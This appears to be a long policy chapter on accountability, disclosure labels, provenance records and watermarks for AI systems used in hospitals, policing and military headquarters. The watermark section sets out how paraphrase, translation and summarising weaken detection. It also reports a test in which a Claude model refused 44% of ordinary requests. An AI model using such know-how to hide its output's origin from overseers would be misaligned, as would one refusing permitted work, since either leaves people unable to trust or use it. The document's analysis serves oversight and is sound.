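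If the person who acts always answers for the result, the nurse is responsible. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns of this outcome with an example in which a chatbot recommends a medicine the patient shouldn't have and people blame the nurse for not catching it. The nurse in our example could have opened the laboratory page and seen that the result was a day old. But if she receives 40 alerts in a shift, checking them all at three minutes each would take two hours. Waiting would also have been dangerous if the alert had been right.

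The laboratory sent a correct result with the correct time, so it bears little responsibility unless it knew that its delays were causing trouble. The supplier could have tested the update with late results. The hospital let the update go live without a silent trial, and it wrote the standing order that removed the doctor from the decision.

It makes sense to divide responsibility in this case. The supplier had a duty to test the update, and the hospital had a duty to check it before letting nurses act on it. The nurse had a narrower duty to notice anything that plainly contradicted the alert, such as the patient's appearance or signs of low potassium on a heart monitor.

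The hospital owes the patient an explanation, because he has no relationship with the supplier and has probably never heard of the update. The supplier should have to give the hospital the technical part of that explanation, and both organizations will depend on lineage records.

Who deserves blame depends on details that the sequence of events leaves out. If the alert displayed yesterday's date in large type and the nurse had time to read it, she deserves some of the blame. Most of the blame falls on the supplier if it never mentioned the change, or on the managers who accept updates if the supplier announced it and nobody at the hospital read the notice. The nurse may blame herself either way. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research suggesting that human operators take on too much of the blame for failures while sharing the credit for successes, so her apology would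 be poor evidence that she was at fault.

The fairest liability arrangement is probably for the hospital to compensate the patient first and then recover a share from the supplier, though actual rules differ between countries. An injured patient then wouldn't have to prove which of the two organisations mishandled a software update. The arrangement would also work if the software failed to issue an alert when it should have, leaving nothing for a nurse to act on.

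Mitchell and colleagues observe that oversight currently falls almost entirely on users, who mostly lack the means to do it well, and want developers and deployers to share the burden. In the potassium case, the hospital and the supplier could each have prevented the error during working hours, with time to think, while the nurse had only a few minutes at four in the morning to catch it.

### Named owners

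A hospital could name an owner for each type of output a system produces, such as its potassium alerts. The owner would have to accept each update before it went live and would receive every report of a wrong alert. The hospital would also need a deputy for nights and holidays, because the software runs all the time.

This might help because, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) explains, people who know they will have to justify a decision make it differently. Accountability can therefore prevent harm as well as assign blame. An owner who expected to explain the potassium alerts to a patient's family would have had a reason to ask what the update changed.

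This claim about incentives is plausible, but it doesn't show how many errors named owners prevent. The arrangement also fails if the owner can't refuse an update or pause the alerts, because the hospital has then only shifted the blame from the nurse to a middle manager.

### Recorded acceptance

Courts have experimented most with recorded acceptance, in which someone states that they have checked a piece of work and takes responsibility for it. UNC Law Library reports that one US state now requires court filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate. Charlotin's database includes an order that made a woman without a lawyer certify every future filing, and another that required an audit of a law firm's knowledge base.

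The court figures don't show clearly whether such measures work. Legal Reader reports 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025, so the threat of sanctions did not stop the problem from growing. Robert's more recent figures from the database show a fall from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline.

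Sanctions may still have contributed. To find out, researchers would need to know how many filings people prepared with AI, so they could compare error rates and not just totals. Legal Reader notes that penalties for similar errors range from a warning to a suspension, which makes the consequences of carelessness harder to predict. Ohio's highest court indefinitely suspended a lawyer in November 2026 for being dishonest about four invented cases, but she had also committed other ethical violations, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

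Recorded acceptance would work differently for an embedded system, because 40 clicks on "accepted" would show little about what the nurse had checked. A more useful record would include who accepted the update and the standing order, what test results they saw and when their approval expires. A hospital makes these decisions a few times a year, so it can reasonably expect someone to read the evidence before accepting.

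### Contract terms

The hospital can also settle some questions in its contract with the supplier before anything goes wrong. The contract could require notice of every update, let the hospital refuse an update or return to the previous version, and give it access to logs and information about known errors. It could also state who pays if an update causes harm. In the potassium case, a week's notice would have given the hospital time to test the update with late results.

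A contract between a hospital and its supplier mainly sets how the two share costs, and the patient never signed it. Its terms also depend on bargaining power, so a small hospital whose supplier holds all its patient records may have to accept whatever the supplier offers.

There is little public evidence on how well any of these terms work, partly because companies rarely publish their contracts. Named owners would be easier to test. A hospital group could appoint them for half of its alert systems and compare how long wrong alerts continue in each half before somebody corrects the cause. Serious harm is rare, so any difference in injuries might take years to appear, but any difference in minor errors would appear much sooner.

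## Labels that tell readers a machine made the product

A commander can question a threat summary as machine work only if he knows that software produced it, and without a label he may not be able to tell. In *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) tested whether people could distinguish AI-written from human-written self-descriptions for dating, job and home-rental sites. Participants did little better than guessing. Many took first-person wording or a mention of family as a sign of a human writer, although a language model can easily produce both.

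Those models are now several generations old, and readers have had years of practice since. *People Who Frequently Use ChatGPT for Writing Tasks Are Accurate and Robust Detectors of AI-Generated Text* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) found that people who often used AI recognised AI-written articles far more reliably than people who rarely did.

An organisation shouldn't rely much on people's ability to recognise AI writing. An article leaves room for style, but a threat summary or a ward handover note follows a fixed format, so a good officer and a good model might write nearly the same sentence. A ranking or a map entry contains no prose to judge. A commander who correctly guesses that AI wrote the summary still doesn't know whether AI also identified the battery.

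### What a detector's flag is worth

Some organisations use software to detect AI text instead. Suppose an agency runs a detector over 1,000 reports, of which AI wrote 100. The detector catches 90% of the AI-written reports and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It therefore flags 90 AI-written reports and 45 of the 900 that people wrote, so 45 of its 135 flags are wrong. The share of flags that are right is:

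$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{0.90 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.90} = \frac{2}{3}$$

The answer depends heavily on how many of the reports AI wrote. If AI wrote 20 of the 1,000, the same detector would flag 18 of them and 49 human-written reports, so nearly three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. If AI wrote 500, 25 of 475 flags would be wrong. The agency therefore needs a rough idea of how much its staff use AI before it can interpret the detector's results.

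An officer whose report is wrongly flagged could be accused of hiding his use of AI, and he may have no way to prove that he typed the report himself. The calculation also works only if each report has a single author, human or machine, which is often not the case.

Trying to detect machine-made material makes most sense when it comes from outside the organisation, because the sender may have a reason to hide the machine's role. An organisation that runs an embedded system can have the software record its output as it produces it, which is much better than guessing afterwards what the machine made.

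### "Machine-generated GEOINT"

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, labels its AI-generated products. Its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, told a conference that a template with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) goes around every one, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. He said that no human hands had touched these products, and that commanders, the defense secretary and the president needed to know this to judge the risk and ask more questions. He suggested that NGA was the first of the 18 US intelligence agencies to routinely use such a label.

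The template also has a matrix that shows which step the machine performed. Whitworth gave two examples, the exploitation of an image (working out what it shows) and the dissemination of the product. If software only sent out an analyst's finding, the finding is as reliable as the analyst who made it, but if software decided that a shape beside a road is a missile launcher, the reader may want a person to check the image.

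The matrix is hard to reconcile with Whitworth's description of the products as "100 percent machine-generated", because if a machine only disseminated a product, a person must have done the earlier work. NGA told Breaking Defense that it could not release the template or the full text of the notices, so outsiders can't tell how the agency resolves this discrepancy.

Software also writes the notice, using information attached to each product. This is probably the only practical way to label products that nobody handles, but if the information is wrong, the notice will be wrong too, and nobody in the process can spot the error.

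Whitworth added that a human may need to double-check the model's work in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. The label does not replace that check. An officer who receives a labelled warning knows that nobody has reviewed it, but may lack the images, training or time to check it.

### Citing AI as a source

Directive 505 requires US intelligence agencies to tell recipients about AI, and Intelligence Community Standard 206-01 covers how analysts cite AI in work based on public and commercial information. Federal News Network reported that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued the standard on 2 December 2024 to replace a 2017 version it had not made public. The standard applies to both generative AI and models that classify things, such as objects in a photograph.

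According to a guide by Pangea Research, the standard treats an AI tool as a source. An analyst who cites a person describes that person's reliability and access to the facts, so an analyst who cites a model should give readers enough detail to judge its contribution. For a language model, these details include the version, the prompt and any standing instructions. For a computer vision model, they include its accuracy and the confidence level above which the analyst accepted a match.

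If a data company only passes on other people's data, the citation should also identify who created or owns the original, where it is stored and any changes made to it. When a source changes rapidly and influenced the conclusions, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year after issuing the product.

Babel Street's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, a blog post by a company with a commercial interest in the field, reproduces the standard's sample description of a generative AI source. The description names an invented platform and quotes the full prompt, which is for a formal report on Beijing and its history with citations from National Geographic. This shows readers what the analyst asked for, but not whether the cited articles exist or whether the analyst opened them. Readers have good reason to want to know both, since more than 2,000 court decisions have dealt with invented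 material.

An analyst who uses an embedded system may have no prompt to cite. She could cite the system's version and when she read an entry, but a reader could check this citation only if somebody had stored the entry. The standard is also narrow, since it doesn't cover a threat map built from the military's own sensors.

Another limit is where the information appears. The parent directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, puts source citations in numbered endnotes. These help another analyst examine the work, but a commander with four minutes won't get to them and also needs a notice on the first page.

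### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to US police, sells a program called Draft One that turns the audio from an officer's camera into a draft report. It uses a variant of ChatGPT and does not process the video. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, investigated the program in 2025 using public records and Axon's manuals.

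The officer fills in bracketed gaps in the software's draft, corrects mistakes, signs an acknowledgement and copies the text into the police report. EFF found that the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. Logs recorded that the officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not which sentences came from the software.

An Axon product manager said the company's software does not save its drafts "by design", because the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon employee argued that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every draft either, but the comparison is weak because those officers are the only authors of their reports. If a suspect says "yeah" to show that he is listening and the report records him as agreeing to an accusation, neither a judge nor the police chief can find out without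 the draft whether the software or the officer introduced the mistake.

*AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes one such error, which Australia's ABC News reported in October. Draft One wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but on the recording she said there had been no threats. An officer caught the error while testing the program on an old case.

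Even a basic label is useful because people can search for it. An agency has to find its AI-drafted reports before it can measure how often they are wrong. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, requires a disclosure in each AI-drafted report, and it used a keyword search to find more than 3,000 of these reports from a four-month period. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't produce a list of theirs.

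### What California requires

In October 2025, California passed Senate Bill 524, which added section 13663 to the Penal Code. The section requires an official police report written with the help of AI to name each AI program used and include this sentence: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to verify that they have reviewed the contents and that the facts are true.

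The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report. It must also keep a record of who used the AI and which recordings went into it. The law does not treat a draft as the officer's own statement, so an officer who deletes a false sentence from the draft has not made that claim.

Keeping the first draft is the most useful of these rules, because a defence lawyer can compare the draft with the signed report. While California's bill was still under debate, EFF pointed out that Draft One, as Axon had built it, could not comply. Utah requires a disclaimer and a certificate of accuracy, but EFF describes only California's law as requiring agencies to keep the first draft.

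The law requires the agency to keep only the first draft, even if an officer generates three and uses the third. Someone who compares that first draft with the signed report could credit the officer with changes that the software made.

The law also defines AI narrowly, as programs that draft reports from camera recordings or from an officer's dictated report, so it may not cover an officer who types notes into an ordinary chatbot. Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026) reports that a judge in a federal case about immigration enforcement in Chicago questioned the agents' credibility after evidence emerged that at least one had used ChatGPT to prepare a use-of-force report.

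Some authorities avoid the problem by keeping AI out of police reports. In December 2025, San Diego's police department told officers that it authorised no AI tools for writing reports (Police1, *San Diego PD prohibits use of AI in report writing*). Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuse police narratives produced with AI help.

### A label that a court could not use

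An Arizona court commissioner released a suspected drink-driver because the label on an AI-assisted police report left out information he needed to weigh the allegations. The state trooper's report ended with a notice that the officer had used a program called Truleo and that all the facts came from the officer's own account. Commissioner Daniel Fenzel wrote that the original account was missing and that he could not tell how much of the narrative the AI had written, so he found no probable cause to hold the suspect, according to ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*.

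In another case involving a Draft One report, Fenzel found probable cause for the lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight for the same reason. He rejected the most serious charge because the facts in the report did not support it, a reason unrelated to AI.

Fenzel's position is understandable, since a court deciding whether to hold someone in jail needs to know whose observations it is reading. But the trooper was worse off for disclosing the AI than if he had kept quiet, which gives other officers a reason not to disclose. The better remedy is to attach the officer's original account, which the commissioner said was missing, and the AI's first draft, so that the court has a way to settle the doubts that disclosure raises.

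### Europe's Article 50

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required several kinds of disclosure since August 2026. People must be informed when they are dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot, unless this is obvious. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated, though the July 2026 amendments gave them extra time to do this for systems already on the market. Organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

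The exceptions are broad. The marking duty does not cover standard editing help or systems that don't substantially change what the user put in. Several of the duties exempt uses that the law authorises for investigating crime. A publisher can leave the notice off a text if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A voluntary code of practice gives practical guidance on marking and labelling.

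The exception for reviewed text makes human review a substitute for the label. If an AI drafts a city's flood warning and an official reviews it, the city can publish it without a label. That is reasonable if the official checked the river levels. But more than a third of the doctors reviewing drafts in the simulated inbox sent the faulty ones unchanged. Readers of the flood warning could not tell that a machine wrote it or how carefully the official had read it.

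The duty to label text for readers also applies to few embedded systems, because it covers only text published to inform the public. Ward alerts, housing lists and threat summaries circulate inside an organisation, and the Act excludes purely military systems.

### When a person and a machine both wrote it

Most AI-assisted documents have more than one author, and the mixture is hard to describe fairly. A label stating what percentage of the words came from AI would be a poor guide to what matters.

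An officer checking a 400-word AI-drafted police report with an error like the one in the Australian test might change only eight words, replacing "had threatened her life" with a statement that she reported no threats. By word count, AI would still have written 98% of the report, although the officer corrected its most important fact. A second officer might rewrite every sentence to sound more like himself but leave the false threat in. Almost all the prose would then be his, but he would not have made the report any more accurate.

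AI can also shape a document without writing any of it, for example by choosing which messages an analyst reads before she writes her assessment without AI help. A label required only for AI-written text would not appear on her assessment.

If the organisation labelled everything that AI touched, nearly every document would soon carry the notice, since staff use AI to search, translate and correct spelling. California's sentence has a milder form of this problem, because its wording is the same whether the software drafted one paragraph or the whole report.

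A more workable rule is to disclose the steps where a mistake could change what the reader does. These would normally include choosing the messages, identifying an object, estimating a probability, translating and drafting. They would not normally include correcting the spelling, though a program that wrongly changes the name of a village could send a convoy to the wrong one. Somebody has to decide which steps to disclose for each kind of product, preferably before the system goes live.

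### One paragraph, two labels

Suppose the seven o'clock summary in the invented headquarters contains this paragraph:

> A probable air defence battery is 2 km north of the bridge. Supply convoys should use the eastern road until further notice.

The headquarters could attach a yes/no label:

> AI helped to produce this summary.

Or it could name the steps and the check:

> An AI merged two sensor images into one probable battery at 06:00 and drafted this paragraph. The duty officer compared the location with the map at 06:40. Nobody has examined the images.

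With the first label, the commander knows to be careful, but not about what. He could distrust the battery, the distance, the advice about the road or the grammar. With the second label, his obvious next step is to have someone open the two images. He can also see that the officer's check was weak, because the location on the map came from the same platform as the paragraph.

A label should describe the human check as carefully as it describes the AI's part. "Reviewed by the duty officer" could mean ten minutes with the images or a glance at the spelling. In the Arizona Draft One report quoted by ABC15, the standard acknowledgement has the officer confirm having reviewed the text "in detail", but officers sign the same words however long they spent. According to Police1, Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs, warned that officers may stop reading carefully after dozens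 of good AI reports. A label that specifies what the reviewer checked, and against what source, is harder to sign out of habit and easier to disprove.

The longer label has drawbacks. If the summary has 30 paragraphs, the commander would have to read 30 such notes, and he would probably skip them. The software would have to fill in most of the details, so it needs a reliable log of each step. The note can also go out of date, for example if the platform revises the battery's position at 06:50. A sensible compromise is to put the short label on the whole summary and the longer one on the few claims that would lead the commander to move a convoy or start an attack.

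### How readers respond to labels

Experiments suggest that a simple AI label makes people more suspicious of content without helping them judge it. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that the label lowered belief in true news headlines as well as false ones. Participants tended to assume that labelled headlines were written entirely by AI, without human supervision, which is a strong argument for labels that describe the human's role.

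*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found in a series of experiments that people who disclose their use of AI also lose other people's trust, which fits what happened to the Arizona trooper. An organisation that relies on staff to label their own work should therefore expect some of them to leave the label off. In an embedded system, software can add the label, so staff don't have to do it themselves.

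In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed people AI-written arguments about public policy. Those who knew that AI had written the argument changed their views about as much as those who didn't. This is compatible with the finding on trust, because someone can trust a writer less and still find the argument convincing. A commander at a headquarters may read "machine-generated", feel properly sceptical and still come away believing the battery exists.

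Suspicion can also lead readers to reject correct work. Suppose 950 of 1,000 AI summaries are correct, and a label leads readers to reject one in five regardless of content. They would reject 190 correct summaries along with 10 wrong ones. To be useful, a label must give readers something to check, so that they reject wrong summaries at a higher rate than correct ones.

These experiments used headlines, political arguments and judgments about other people. A nurse or watch officer would see the same label hundreds of times a month, and short experiments can't show whether they would stop noticing it or learn from experience when the system tends to be wrong.

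### True claims, false claims and missing labels

A critic could object that this effort is misdirected, because readers need to know whether a claim is true and a label only identifies who made it. The case of the Minab school supports this objection. People classified the site as a military facility, so an accurate label would have marked the false entry as human work and might have made it look more reliable.

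Knowing a product's origin still has some value because it helps readers judge which mistakes to look for. A language model may produce a reference that does not exist, while an old human record is more likely to be out of date. Readers also learn whom to ask about the reasoning. An analyst can explain why she thought a building was a barracks, but a model asked for its reasons may only produce another plausible paragraph.

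The more serious worry is that readers will assume unlabelled work has been verified. Suppose AI wrote 100 of an agency's 1,000 reports, and staff labelled only 70 of those. If 5% of the AI reports and 3% of the human ones contain a serious error, the 70 labelled reports contain 3.5 errors on average. The 930 unlabelled reports contain 28.5, 27 of them in reports that people wrote. Readers who check unlabelled reports less carefully would therefore be less careful with the reports that contain 89% of the errors.

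An agency can reduce this risk by putting the same short notice on every product, whether a person or a machine made it. The notice would show who or what produced the main claim, who checked it, when, and against what. For most human work, the notice would quite often read "not checked", which may embarrass managers. On the Minab entry, it would have shown that the last check of how each building was used was years before the war, or had no date.

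## Records that trace an output back to its sources

A notice can give the date of the last human check only if somebody stored that date in a lineage record.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published *PROV-DM*, a general model for such records, in 2013. The model has three basic elements. An entity is a thing with some fixed features, such as a report or an image. An activity, such as translation, happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for what happened.

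Links between these elements show that an activity used or generated an entity, that one entity derives from another, or that an agent took part in an activity. An agent can also act on behalf of a second agent, and the second agent keeps some of the responsibility. For example, a translation program acts on behalf of the language section that runs it.

### One sentence, three steps back

Suppose the seven o'clock summary in the invented headquarters contains the sentence "The bridge is closed." Its record might look like this:

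| Entity | Activity that generated it | Agent | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source report, in Turkish | Interview with a lorry driver, Monday 18:00 | A sergeant | "Soldiers have closed the bridge, I hear." |
| Translation | Machine translation, Monday 18:05 | A translation model, for the language section | "Soldiers have closed the bridge." |
| Summary | Machine summary of 40 reports, Tuesday 05:30 | A language model, for the intelligence section | "Bridge closed by soldiers." |
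| Briefing sentence | Editing, Tuesday 06:40 | The duty officer | "The bridge is closed." |

Turkish has a verb ending for events that the speaker didn't witness. The driver used it, but the translation dropped it, so the commander can't tell from the final sentence that the driver never saw the closed bridge. An officer who follows the links back reaches the driver's original words in three steps.

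An entity needs fixed features so that a link to it always leads to the same information. W3C gives the example of a car driven from Boston to Cambridge, which a record can treat as two entities, the car in Boston and the car in Cambridge. The threat map's entries at 06:00 and 06:05 should likewise be two entities. Otherwise, anyone who follows a link from the morning summary will see the map's current entry instead of the one the summary used.

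Derivation is harder to record than use. In another of W3C's examples, a painter mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas, so the painting doesn't derive from that paint. The summary program read 40 reports, and software can easily log all 40 as used. The officer wants to know which of them led to the sentence about the bridge, but W3C doesn't specify how to determine that.

If the headquarters had the program summarise one report at a time, the source of each summary would be obvious, but the program would miss connections between reports. *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), an issue of the US National Security Agency's research journal The Next Wave, describes this problem in a prototype that answers analysts' questions from a large set of documents. If one batch of documents links person A to person B and another links B to person C, a model that reads the batches separately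 may never connect A to C.

### What to store at each step

For each step, the headquarters would need to store:

- the exact version of every input, with the dates when the event happened, when somebody reported it and when the system read it
- the model's name, version and settings
- the instructions, including standing ones that an engineer wrote months earlier
- the output as the system issued it
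- every human edit, with the wording before and after
- every approval, with the person's name, the time and what they looked at

The three dates in the first item can be years apart. A system may read a file this morning that somebody wrote last week about a building they last saw in 2016. If the record keeps only the most recent date, the information looks new.

The output needs to be stored along with the inputs and instructions. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question proposed by a US Air Force intelligence unit, points out that a language model can give different outputs for identical inputs. An investigator who runs the model again may therefore get a different summary from the one the officer read.

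The wording before and after each edit shows who introduced an error. If the summary program wrote "reportedly closed" and the duty officer deleted "reportedly" to save space, changing the program won't help.

Even a complete record covers only the information that reached the system, so the record for the Minab target would not have included the analyst's 2019 note.

### Why an echo should not raise confidence

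Lineage records matter most when several reports seem to agree. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the bridge is closed, which is odds of 1 to 4. A report then arrives that is four times likelier if the bridge is closed than if it is open. The analyst multiplies the odds by four, and does so again for a second, independent report of the same strength:

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} = \frac{1}{4} \;\xrightarrow{\;\times 4\;}\; 1 \;\xrightarrow{\;\times 4\;}\; 4$$

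Odds of 1 correspond to a probability of 50%, and odds of 4 to 80%.

Now suppose the second report is a machine summary of the first. The program will summarise the first report whether the bridge is open or closed, so the summary should leave the analyst's estimate at 50%. An analyst who doesn't know where the summary came from will go to 80%. If the headquarters reroutes convoys at 75%, it will reroute this one because the analyst counted one lorry driver's remark twice. Three such summaries, each mistaken for a new report, would take the analyst from 50% to over 98%.

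Partial dependence is more common and harder to handle. Two drivers might have heard the rumour at the same petrol station, but one also noticed that no traffic was coming the other way. If, given the first report, the second is 1.5 times as likely when the bridge is closed as when it is open, the probability of a closure rises from 50% to 60%. A lineage record can show that the reports overlap, but someone still has to judge how much they overlap.

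With derivation links, software can check whether two reports come from the same original. The threat map could then avoid raising its confidence when a message derives from its own summary. The check fails when a link is missing, for example because someone read the summary and repeated it over the radio in their own words. It can also discount reports too much. If two drivers each saw the closed bridge, their reports are still two sightings, even if the same model translated both and may have made the same mistakes in each.

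An enemy can also make sources look independent before their material enters the system. Krohley (2025), in *Anchoring Intelligence*, warns that a single AI system can run thousands of fake accounts, so that seemingly unrelated posts on different platforms all support one story. He expects US military AI platforms to take in such material, because the military gets much of its information about civilian populations from the open internet. A lineage record would trace ten of these posts to ten accounts, making the story look well supported. Krohley's main remedy is to give these platforms more observations from people on the ground, such as someone sent to look at the bridge.

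### How a signed record works

A lineage record is weak evidence if anyone can change it unnoticed. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard for signed records that travel with a file. C2PA's *Content Credentials* sets out the process, which in simplified form has five steps:

1. The software that makes or edits a file writes statements about it, for example that it created the file at a certain time.
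2. It computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content, and adds it to the statements.
3. It lists the statements in a "claim" and signs the claim with a secret key.
4. It packs the statements, claim and signature into a "manifest", which it usually stores inside the file.
5. The reader's software computes the hash again, checks the signature, and checks that a recognised authority vouched for the signer and has not withdrawn its certificate.

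When someone edits the file, their software adds a new manifest and lists the earlier version as an "ingredient". C2PA (2025) also allows a prompt to be an ingredient, so a chain of manifests can record much the same history as W3C's links. A trusted time-stamp matters for later investigations because the manifest otherwise becomes invalid when the signer's certificate expires.

A valid signature shows that the file and its record still match and that the holder of a particular key signed them, but not that the content is true. If the duty officer signs a file that contains "The bridge is closed", the signature is valid even if the bridge is open. *Content Credentials* (2025), by the NSA and Australian, Canadian and British partners, describes the record as a set of claims by someone who verifiably signed them. The signer also decides how much to include, so a valid record may leave out a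 step such as machine translation.

The signature is also only as reliable as the device that makes it. In September 2025, a user showed that the multiple exposure function on a Nikon Z6 III camera could get around the authenticity check, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued. Some verification sites still went on accepting the falsified images, heise online's *Photo news* reported.

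A missing record doesn't show that something is fake. People may leave a record out to protect their privacy, and old cameras and programs can't produce one. The NSA warns that as signed records spread, the public may start to suspect anything without one. In a headquarters, that suspicion would fall more heavily on a sergeant's handwritten notes than on reports from an officer's new software.

The C2PA standard works least well for text, which is a problem for organisations that mostly produce text. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, say that secure records work for text only in formats that can carry them, such as Office documents and PDFs. The latest version of the standard, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), dates from the same month, and C2PA has announced that manifests now work in plain text documents too. But if an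 officer copies one sentence from a signed briefing into a chat message, the signature can't authenticate the sentence, because it covers the original file.

### Hidden marks in the wording

A statistical watermark is in the words themselves, so it stays with a passage that someone copies. Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a well-known version in 2023. Before the model picks each word, the software uses the preceding text to choose a pseudorandom share of the vocabulary, and makes the model somewhat likelier to pick from it. A reader notices nothing, but someone who can reconstruct the choices can count how many words come from the marked share. (Strictly, the software works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

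If the marked share is γ and the text has T words, unmarked text should contain about γT marked words by chance. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives the test, in which *g* is the number of marked words found:

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

In an unmarked 200-word text with γ = 0.5, about 100 words would count as marked by chance. If the detector finds 130, z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2, and roughly one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score at least that high. If it finds 110, z is 1.4, a score that about one in 13 unmarked texts would reach.

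These odds are somewhat too favourable. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026) found that the scores of unmarked text don't quite follow the normal curve on which these odds are based, because some words tend to occur together. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the test raised more false alarms than its theory allows. An organisation should therefore set its threshold by running the detector on its own human-written documents.

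Watermarks are also harder to detect in short texts. If 65% of the words are marked, a 200-word text has a detection score of 4.2, but a 30-word alert has a score of only 1.6. Alerts also have fixed wording, which leaves the model few word choices it can use to embed a watermark. A watermark would therefore rarely reveal that a short message repeats the threat map's own summary.

### Which marks survive

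Editing weakens a watermark by more than the share of words changed. Suppose the software uses only the preceding word to choose the marked share, and an editor replaces 30% of the words at random. A mark survives only if both the word and the one before it are unchanged, which is true of 49% of the words. The expected score of the 200-word text then falls from 4.2 to about 2.1. Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026) explain in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* that using more of the preceding words makes the watermark harder for outsiders to discover but easier to break by editing.

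Results from recent tests of light editing look better. *ByteMark* (2026) randomly deleted 15% of the words from marked texts or inserted 15% extra tokens. For four of the five watermarks tested, including SynthID, a marked text still scored higher than a human one more than 95% of the time (an AUC above 0.95). However, a detector with a threshold set on clean text can still miss many edited texts.

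Heavier rewriting makes a watermark harder to detect. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested three kinds of watermark on a model trained to add them when instructed in its prompt. Without any rewriting, the detection AUC was at least 0.99.

| Change to the text | AUC across the three watermarks |
|---|---|
| One paraphrase | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| Three paraphrases in a row | 0.80 to 0.87 |
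| Translation into French and back | 0.93 to 0.98 |
| Summary, then expansion to full length | 0.60 to 0.89 |

The last row is the most relevant to briefings, because producing one normally involves summarising. At 0.60, the detector is only slightly better than chance. The translation test is less informative because the text was translated back into English. A briefing left in French shares almost no words with its English original, so a watermark that depends on exact words is unlikely to survive. Schäfer and colleagues designed a watermark that gives similar marks to words with similar meanings. It had the highest detection rate after translation in their own tests, but they still call paraphrasing and translation major challenges.

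An outsider may also be unable to tell whether a model uses a watermark at all. Anthropic has announced that its models released after 2 August 2026 carry a version of SynthID, but Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, could not confirm this without the key. A published test of a Claude model that Anthropic describes as marked found no watermark in any of ten set-ups. A redesigned test found a pattern, but the model refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals were uneven enough to make the planned result inconclusive. An unmarked model from another company later produced a pattern of about the same size. These results do not show that the watermark is missing, but a headquarters would need a detector from Anthropic to use it.

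Even a perfect detector would only establish that a certain model wrote the words, and the officer couldn't use it to trace them back to the lorry driver. Schäfer and colleagues note that an organisation that hosts its own model can usually switch the watermark off. Watermarks, like AI-text detectors, are therefore most useful for material from outside the organisation.

### Citations and explanations written by the model

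Many AI systems attach citations to their answers, but these aren't a reliable record of where the answers came from. A cited source may not exist, may exist but not support the claim, or may support the claim even though the model got it from somewhere else.

Researchers have mostly measured whether citations support the text. For *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang had people check answers from four AI search engines. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested medical answers and found that about 30% of the individual statements by GPT-4o with web search had no support in the sources it cited.

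Both studies tested systems that newer ones have since replaced, so neither gives a failure rate for a system that an agency would install in late 2026. The agency can measure its own system's rate by checking 200 citations, which takes ten hours at three minutes each. If 20 of them fail, the true rate is probably between 6% and 15%.

The Next Wave describes an automatic version of this check. Software extracts the factual statements from both the retrieved documents and the model's answer, then compares the two sets. A statement that appears only in the answer may be invented. This comparison would have caught a bridge that no report mentioned, but it would have caught the missing "I hear" only if the software treated hearsay as part of the statement.

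Another prototype in the same article assigns a secrecy classification to each part of a government document. The researchers instructed the model to cite the rule it relied on, and they say this lets users verify that it followed policy. A user can check whether the cited rule justifies the classification, which may be enough, but the citation doesn't prove that the model used the rule to decide. This limitation matters for circular reporting, where the analyst has to know which reports a claim came from, not just which ones agree with it.

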